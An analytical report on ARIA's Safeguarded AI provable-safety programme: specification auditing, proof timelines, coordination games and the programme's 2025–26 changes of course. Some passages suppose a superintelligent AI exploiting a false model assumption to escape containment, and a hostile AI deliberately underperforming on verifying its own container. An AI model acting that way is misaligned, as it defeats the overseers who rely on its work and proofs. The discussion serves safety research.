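Ye's team used AI proofs to find bad specifications. An agent in Vero can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that two specifications contradict each other. If one said that new accounts have a balance of zero and another said that no account ever has less than ten dollars, an agent could prove that they conflict. This exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. However, a specification that is consistent but wrong still passes the audit, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that people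 still have to read every specification.

### Specifications can get cheaper too

Specifications may not always be this slow to write. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In the duplicates example, one question would be enough. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 percent of AI-written code when they used TiCoder, up from 40 percent without it.

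Another system, 3DGen, translated the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions, from which a verified tool generated parsers for 20 network formats. Parsers are one of the main ways attackers get into a system, so this is an important gain. The translation was possible because engineers had already agreed on the standards and written them down.

Much of what the complete program needs is not written down in any document. For a power grid, somebody has to decide how much blackout risk to accept in exchange for cheaper electricity, and who bears that risk. ARIA wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about such choices, and formal bargaining procedures for combining their preferences. AI can prepare the options and explain their consequences, but people still have to meet and settle their disagreements, and they may reasonably refuse to be hurried.

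AI assistance with specifications also lacks the protection that makes AI-written proofs attractive. A proof checker rejects a bad proof from an untrustworthy system, but if the system suggests a specification with a subtle hole, automated checks will catch it only if the hole makes the specification inconsistent or shows up in a test.

### Auditing a model of the world

World models make this harder. Dalrymple expects proofs about large systems to become too complex to understand, while the scientific assumptions behind them stay "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole. He thinks the assumptions can stay comprehensible because good scientific theories are short, unlike good engineering designs, which can have billions of parts.

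Suppose the assumptions come to 100,000 statements, and two scientists spend a day checking each one. The audit would take 200,000 working days, or about 900 person-years, which a thousand scientists could do in eleven months. So it might fit into a short window if somebody could recruit a thousand qualified scientists at once. AI could draft the statements much faster than people can, but it might also draft ten times as many, and the same scientists would then need nine years to check them.

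If the auditors overlook one false statement in a thousand, a hundred remain. A single one can be enough to "prove" that a dangerous design is safe. Stronger provers increase this risk. A weak AI system will probably never notice the false statement, but a superintelligent one that wants to get a design out of the box may search for it. As in Vero's audit, AI systems could search for contradictions before anyone relies on the model, which would catch some of the errors. But a false statement that contradicts nothing else in the model can be found only by comparing it with the world, and some comparisons are slow. Checking a model of how reservoirs behave over a winter takes at least a winter.

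### What one slow step costs

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the total time falls to (1 − p) + p/k of the original. If proofs take half of the time, even instant proofs can only halve the total.

Here are invented numbers for the eight-year program, with its steps one after another.

| Step | Without AI | Proofs 100 times faster | Specifications and models also twice as fast |
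|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and auditing specifications | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Building world models and testing them | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Writing proofs | 4 years | 0.04 years | 0.04 years |
| Installing the result | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 8 years | 4.04 years | 2.54 years |

Cutting the program to about four years doubled the value of a threshold program in the earlier example, from 0.30 to 0.60. But speeding up proofs further barely helps. If AI makes proofs 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the program ends 13 days sooner. By contrast, writing specifications and models twice as fast would save a year and a half. Neither change would finish the program within a two-year window.

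A team could shorten the calendar time by installing the first verified components while others are still specifying the next ones. How much AI helps also depends on the domain. For a cryptographic routine with a published standard, proofs may be nine tenths of the work, so AI could make the whole job nearly ten times faster. For a medicine supply chain, where the team had to interview 80 people before it could model anything, proofs may be only a fifth of the work, so AI could make the job at most 25 percent faster.

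One year is also optimistic for installing the complete program, because every developer able to build dangerous AI has to take part, and faster proving won't make unwilling developers join.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to redo proofs easily. When code changes every week, as in libcrux, its proofs can stop matching it. If an AI system could repair them overnight, verified software might no longer be limited mainly to slow-moving fields, but there is no evidence for this yet.

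### Strong provers before the danger, or at the same time?

The speed-up helps only if there is enough time between when AI becomes able to do most of the proving and when it becomes dangerous enough that the gatekeepers must be working. This interval could last years in a slow takeoff but only weeks in a fast one.

In the table's last column, the program needs 2.54 years with AI help. If strong provers come in 2027 and the danger in 2032, there is time to complete the program and retry the parts that fail. If the danger comes six months after the provers, the proofs would be finished quickly, but everything else would be missing.

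Even in a fast takeoff, there is some reason to expect AI to become excellent at proofs well before it can do everything else, because proving is unusually easy to train when a checker grades every attempt automatically. The results on mathematics fit this picture, and the results on small repositories suggest that the useful period between the two has already begun. However, an AI system that can work out why one program is safe can often work out why another is unsafe. The systems that prove well today are general models such as GPT-5.5, not specialized provers, and they are also getting better at finding flaws in software.

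Dalrymple has given up the original goal. He still considers it technically feasible, but he thinks the method comes too late, and he no longer expects everyone able to build dangerous AI to agree to use it. He now wants the tools to help well-behaved AI systems build reliable software and prove things to each other.

### Preparing for provers that do not exist yet

If proofs will be quick to produce later, the time before then is better spent on the work that will still be slow. Suppose strong provers arrive in two years. A team that waits for them before starting the program finishes after 2 + 2.54 = 4.54 years. A team that starts writing specifications and models by hand now has done two of the three years' work when the provers arrive. It completes the rest in half a year with AI help, then adds the proofs and the installation, and finishes after 3.54 years. Starting now therefore shortens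 the gap needed between the arrival of strong provers and the arrival of dangerous systems from about two and a half years to about a year and a half.

In a takeoff that lasts a month, neither team finishes. Only components already installed would help, and only if they work without the rest of the program.

Preparation includes building a place to store the proofs. Today's proof tools serve people who work on a few files at a time. ARIA is funding Kolm, a proof assistant that is mainly a decentralized database and will check proofs piece by piece while many AI agents build them together. Dalrymple expects the gains to come from very many cooperating agents, "a million geniuses in a data center", and they would need an efficient way to build on each other's results. The developers plan to let people call Kolm from Lean and import proofs Lean has already checked. The interview describes the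 code as very early.

Under ARIA's design goals, such a database would differ from a folder of files in three ways. Each agent would work on its own copy, so a thousand agents could explore different routes without waiting for each other. The database could refuse an entry that comes without a proof, so anything stored as a theorem would be true, provided the checker is correct and its axioms are true. When two agents' changes conflict, it would report which constraint they violate.

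In the earlier example, the reader passes messages to the storer, whose contract allows at most 1,000 bytes. If one agent added a backup tool that sends the storer 5,000 bytes, the database would reject the combination and report which assumption was broken.

Vero offers some indirect support for shared storage of helper theorems. In 80 of the 82 completed runs, agents proved at least one helper theorem that they used for two or more specifications, and helpers made up more than 70 percent of the proof text in the median run. An agent that could look up helpers instead of proving them again would have a head start. *CSLib* (2026), an open library of computer science in Lean, would provide some of these shared theorems for future verification projects.

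Preparation can also go to waste, since a future AI system might build a better proof database in an afternoon. ARIA has already stopped funding specialized AI models after general ones advanced faster than it had expected. Audited specifications seem less likely to be wasted, because their value comes from responsible people having understood and agreed to them. But they may also become outdated if the power grid of 2030 no longer resembles the one people described in 2026.

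### If the AI does not cooperate

The plan assumes that strong AI systems will do the work when asked. ARIA lists this among its open questions and is monitoring whether to assume that leading models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". It writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

The proof checker gives no protection against an AI system that deliberately underperforms. A hostile system asked to verify the software of its own container could not get a false proof accepted, but it could choose not to find a true one, and on a hard problem this would look the same as an honest failure. People could give the task to several unrelated models, since one valid proof is enough. They could also finish the proofs for the container while the available models are still weak enough to be harmless, which is another reason to do that part first.

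The opposite danger is that the work makes AI stronger, because formal proofs are excellent training material. A model writes thousands of attempts, the checker keeps the correct ones, and the developers train the next version on those. Lahiri reports that a system trained in roughly this way on Rust programs reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o prompted without examples. *CSLib* credits Mathlib, the Lean library that mathematicians built to do mathematics, with "a critical role" in training AI for mathematical reasoning.

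Provable-safety researchers may now be doing the same for software. *Hidden Theorems* (2026) suggests training AI on existing proofs about seL4, the CompCert compiler and aircraft collision avoidance, because this could improve its reasoning about programs whose data changes as they run. Better reasoning about programs would help with verification, and probably also with attacking software and building AI. ARIA publishes its work on tools under open licenses by default, so any company can train on the results.

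Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding, so one more public library probably changes little. A large collection of automatically graded tasks about real software may matter more. If such work saves the program a year and brings dangerous AI a month closer, it is worthwhile if the program finishes in time. Otherwise, the world has lost a month and has only the parts of the program that work on their own.

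## What did the largest public program do when its window shortened?

ARIA's provable-safety program, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. When time ran short, ARIA cancelled one of the program's three main parts, replaced most of its plans for another, and changed the purpose of the whole program. It made these changes between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

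### A demonstration meant to change minds

Dalrymple published the original thesis in early 2024. He wanted to run a gatekeeper in at least one real industry. He divided the work into three parts, each of which would answer an objection from skeptics.

| Part | Objection | Planned answer | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | Software in which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications | Kept, with more money |
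| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified ones, at least in simulation | Cancelled |
| Applications | Even if such systems worked, companies would use ordinary AI instead | An organization that uses one in its real operations | Physical applications end after the first phase, and cybersecurity takes their place |

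ARIA wrote in the thesis that success with any one of the three would make the program valuable, and that success with all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". By this account, each success adds to the payoff, and the last adds the most.

Under a call for proposals that ARIA published in June 2025, theorists would deliver the full definition of the modelling language in September 2026. Programmers would finish implementing it in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or pilots by the end of that year, three or four months later. Even if the application teams had started with early versions of the tools, a six-month delay in the theory would probably have pushed the demonstration past the end of the program.

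The demonstration was also only a means to an end. Dalrymple hoped it would convince the governments and companies able to build advanced AI to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the worst danger had passed. He modelled their choice as a game. Their best move depended on how many years this careful route would take, and on what share of the profits of unrestricted AI it would bring in the meantime. The boundaries shift with the profit share, but ARIA describes them roughly like this:

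- If the careful route takes more than about 25 years, the players are in deadlock. They would rather all race than all wait.
- If it takes about 14 to 25 years, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They would rather all wait than all race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.
- If it takes less than about 14 years, they are in a stag hunt. Each does best by waiting, as long as the others wait too.

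Dalrymple put the general belief in 2024 at 30 years and 3 percent of the profits, which is deadlock. He hoped that a successful program would change it to 13 years and 6 percent, just inside the stag hunt. (He thought the truth would be better still, at 10 years and 20 percent.)

This gave the plan a threshold in people's beliefs as well as one in adoption. If the program had convinced everyone that the careful route takes 20 years, it would have taken 10 of the 17 years Dalrymple wanted off their estimates, and the players would still have raced. Agreement becomes possible only when the estimate falls below about 14 years. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because in a stag hunt each player waits only if it trusts the others to wait. A 13-year wait starting in 2024 would have lasted until 2037.

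### The team that ARIA decided not to hire

In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, to one organization to develop the AI side of the gatekeeper. The organization would adapt leading AI models to help experts write world models, reason consistently from those world models, prove that a plan is safe, and train small controllers that are easy to check.

ARIA wanted a British non-profit for this, with excellent security and a board that would put humanity's interests first. It ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet these standards, though they could set up a separate non-profit. ARIA had reason to be careful, having warned in its original thesis that this work would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents.

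The deadline was 1 October 2025, and ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. Dalrymple then told Ammann and ARIA's technology chief that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" In an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

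He explained that over the previous twelve months every leading model had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He therefore expected many of the capabilities that the team was supposed to develop "to come online soon by default". The application form had asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking general progress in AI into account.

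In terms of the payoff model, Dalrymple cancelled the team because others would do the work anyway, not because the team would finish too late. The AI progress that shortened the window had also made part of the program unnecessary.

So far he seems to have been right about proofs, since the best results on whole repositories of Lean code come from general models such as GPT-5.5. There is less evidence about the team's other tasks, such as training a power-grid controller with a proven limit on its failure rate. ARIA also gave up the safeguards it had wanted around the work, because the capabilities will now come from the kind of company it had ruled out as a host, with whatever governance and security that company chooses.

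### Safe products for a world with open access

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications, which would have taken two to four areas to full products. Nine teams had started the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA said it might extend a few of their projects that had made exceptional progress.

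ARIA gave a new reason this time. It had wanted the applications to demonstrate a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that companies might keep the most dangerous models away from the public. A grid operator might then have welcomed a gatekeeper as the only way to use such a model. By early 2026, ARIA considered the assumption false. If anyone can use an equally capable model without a gatekeeper, a proof about a medicine warehouse does not stop someone from using that model to plan an attack.

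The assumption may still come true. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple said that the United States and China could plausibly agree to offer their strongest models only to vetted organizations, because both could keep racing in military and economic uses. Gatekeepers might then become somewhat more appealing again, but most of the teams that ARIA had prepared to build them would have finished and moved on.

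### One language, different users

In spring 2026 Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The thesis that ARIA published under her name in May describes timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely and turns to "societal resilience", which means making society better able to withstand attacks and failures. In 2024 ARIA had treated defense against rogue AI as an eventual use of guaranteed systems, once people had agreed to develop AI that way. The new thesis puts resilience first and does not rely on worldwide agreement.

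The theory behind the tools barely changed. Both theses call for a common language for combining many kinds of mathematical model and expressing two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers know roughly how often wind of each strength hits an aircraft, but for an attacker's next move they may have only a list of possibilities, without probabilities. A language that handles both suits a power grid as well as a computer under attack, so ARIA could change the applications and keep the theory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and when the director changed, it said that contracts, funding and objectives for the tools would stay the same.

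The intended users did change. In 2024, ARIA imagined human experts writing the models with help from AI assistants. In the new plan, many AI agents write the models and proofs while a small human team directs and audits them.

The parties who would rely on the proofs changed too. The ultimate vision in the first thesis was a platform where countries and companies could check each other's AI systems against international rules. The revised thesis has more modest examples, such as a regulator accepting a supplier's safety case. ARIA writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". In this example, the set has two members, the regulator and the supplier. Both must still take part, but that is a far lower threshold than needing every developer able to build dangerous AI.

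The machine-learning non-profit was to take over maintenance of the tools' code in autumn 2027, but the cancellations ended that plan. ARIA now lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions it is still trying to answer, and the program ends a few months after the planned handover.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which it calls "long-horizon technical bets", and it expects other people to build the most important applications after the program has ended. This is surprising, because a funder who thinks the window has shortened would normally spend less on such work. ARIA says the money increases the speed of delivery as well as the ambition, and Dalrymple expects the tools to become more valuable as AI models get better at using them. Whether this was a good choice depends on when dangerous AI arrives. People will have had years to build on the tools if it arrives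 in 2032, but a few months if it arrives in early 2028.

### Eight weeks at a time

The new applications suit a short window much better. Dalrymple told ARIA that he favored information technology partly because feedback comes much faster there. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Small "Blue Teams" of typically two to four people build the software, and an independent "Red Team" tries to break it. They work in cycles of eight weeks:

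1. For six weeks, a Blue Team builds a component and proves its key security properties. The Red Team can see all of this work.
2. For one week, the Red Team attacks the component and reports what it tried and what succeeded.
3. For one week, the Blue Team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

If the money or the time ran out after any cycle, the components from earlier cycles would still exist.

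ARIA also prefers targets that form a "tractability ladder", where the early steps are useful on their own and prepare the team for harder ones. One of its examples is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers. The threat is a stranger who sends arbitrary bytes to the server. A team could start by verifying the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in. It could then verify the code that carries several sessions over one connection, and finish with a complete server that can replace existing ones.

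The first step covers most of what a stranger can reach before logging in, so a large part of the value could come early, but only if somebody fits the new code into an SSH server that people already use. Otherwise, users get nothing until the team completes the whole replacement. ARIA tries to prevent such delays by judging teams on their path to adoption as well as their proofs. If a team has taken no steps to commercialize or deploy its system within a year of the project's end, ARIA may reassign the rights or require the team to release the code.

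The plan also relies heavily on AI. Three people working for 15 months provide less than four person-years of labor, while the seL4 kernel took 27 by ARIA's count. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. With breaks, about seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so a team could spend up to about £1.4 million on computing, around half of a typical grant of £2.5 to £3.5 million.

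The verdicts of ARIA's Red Team will be weaker evidence than those from HACMS. HACMS testers had six weeks for each attack, while the Red Team has one week per cycle and may have to attack up to five systems in parallel. However, the Red Team can observe each system as it is developed, and it will return to the same teams many times.

ARIA had planned to fund three to six Blue Teams. By October 2026, it listed eight cybersecurity projects, and in November it was still accepting applications. The first cycle would have ended in late October if it started on time, but ARIA does not seem to have published any Red Team reports yet.

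Events that autumn supported ARIA's view that the need is urgent. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days later the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI. The same package included AI tools to find flaws in critical infrastructure. If finding and patching flaws protects most systems in time, verified components will add less than ARIA hopes. The PHP flaws suggest that patching may not be fast enough, but also that many attacks will come before the last of ARIA's components is ready in November 2027.

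### A coalition instead of a gatekeeper

Dalrymple has moved further from the original plan than ARIA has. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said that in everything he did from 2022 until 2025, he assumed researchers would develop a safe method and international coordination would make every player with enough computing power follow it. He has given up that assumption. He said the method "would need to have been ready now" to keep people from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

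(The transcript is automatic and has some errors. In one place Dalrymple seems to say that AI systems are "not emergently going to be aligned", meaning that they will not turn out well-behaved on their own. That contradicts the rest of the conversation, so the software probably misheard him.)

Time was only one of his reasons. He also pointed to a Chinese effort, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025, to get around the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He argued that China's leaders have reason to believe the effort will work, and that this alone makes an agreement to slow down unrealistic. He also thinks people see the risks as lower now than they did in 2024. In some cases, he said, companies or governments "would be happier racing than if everyone were magically to slow down", which is the deadlock in his 2024 model. By his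 account, then, some of the players are still in that deadlock, though the program never had a working gatekeeper with which to persuade them.

Dalrymple now expects some AI systems to go rogue whatever anyone does. But he also expects many well-behaved ones, and he wants them to form a coalition that prevents the rogues from causing a catastrophe. They would use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other. For example, if one AI system repairs a flaw in an operating system that thousands of others use, the others may have no reliable way to examine its motives. If the repair comes with a proof, they can check the proof and install the repair without trusting the sender. Dalrymple thinks rogue systems would cooperate less well because each would have its own goals.

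The coalition needs far fewer participants than the gatekeeper plan. If one of ten equally powerful systems misbehaves, the gatekeeper plan fails, but the coalition might hold. Dalrymple would like the coalition to have between five and 31 centers of power that run on different models, so that no single defector could bring it down. However, the coalition works only against attacks that defenders can block. If the misbehaving system released a virus, the other nine systems' proofs about their software would not keep people from falling ill.

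A coalition of AI systems also needs more than proofs. One system can prove to another that its program meets a specification, but this does not show that it will keep its promises next month. So the plan depends on most of the AI systems being well-behaved to begin with, whereas Dalrymple designed the gatekeeper to work with AI that might be hostile. His confidence that most systems will behave well comes largely from his own long conversations with successive models, and from the commercial pressure on companies to sell products that don't deceive their customers. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 percent, but he admits that his evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it.

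### Why changing course was cheap

ARIA lost little money because it had planned to spend in stages. It funded theory first and gave the application teams small grants to study their industries before choosing which teams to back. When it cancelled the machine-learning team, the £18 million was unspent. Its main losses were the preparatory work of up to five teams and part of the value of the nine application projects. If ARIA had founded the machine-learning organization in 2024, it would have paid for some capabilities that general models were about to acquire anyway. Staged spending helps whenever the length of the window is uncertain, whether the payoff is proportional or has a threshold.

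One funder's decision to keep going is weak evidence that unfinished provable-safety work holds its value. The tools may have survived for reasons that have little to do with their usefulness. A general mathematical language can serve almost any purpose, and an agency with 22 theory projects under way has good reason to find them a new purpose. Use by people outside the program would be stronger evidence, but that was not yet possible when Dalrymple gave his interview. ARIA also has not published a comparison with what the same money could have done elsewhere, such as in faster patching or AI control research.

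The tools also remained useful only because ARIA accepted a smaller goal. The original aim was to make it safe for everyone to use the full potential of superhuman AI. The current aim is to make important software, and later some physical systems, much harder to break. A donor who in 2024 valued the first goal at 100 and the second at 5 would think the program has lost 95 percent of its value, even though it has kept most of its work. A donor who never believed in a worldwide agreement might think the program has finally found something worth doing.

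The reason for ending the machine-learning team could also apply to what replaced it. If general AI models can soon design their own modelling languages and verify an SSH server without special tools, the £18 million will have funded another project that others would have done anyway. ARIA plans to keep adjusting its targets as AI improves and has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.
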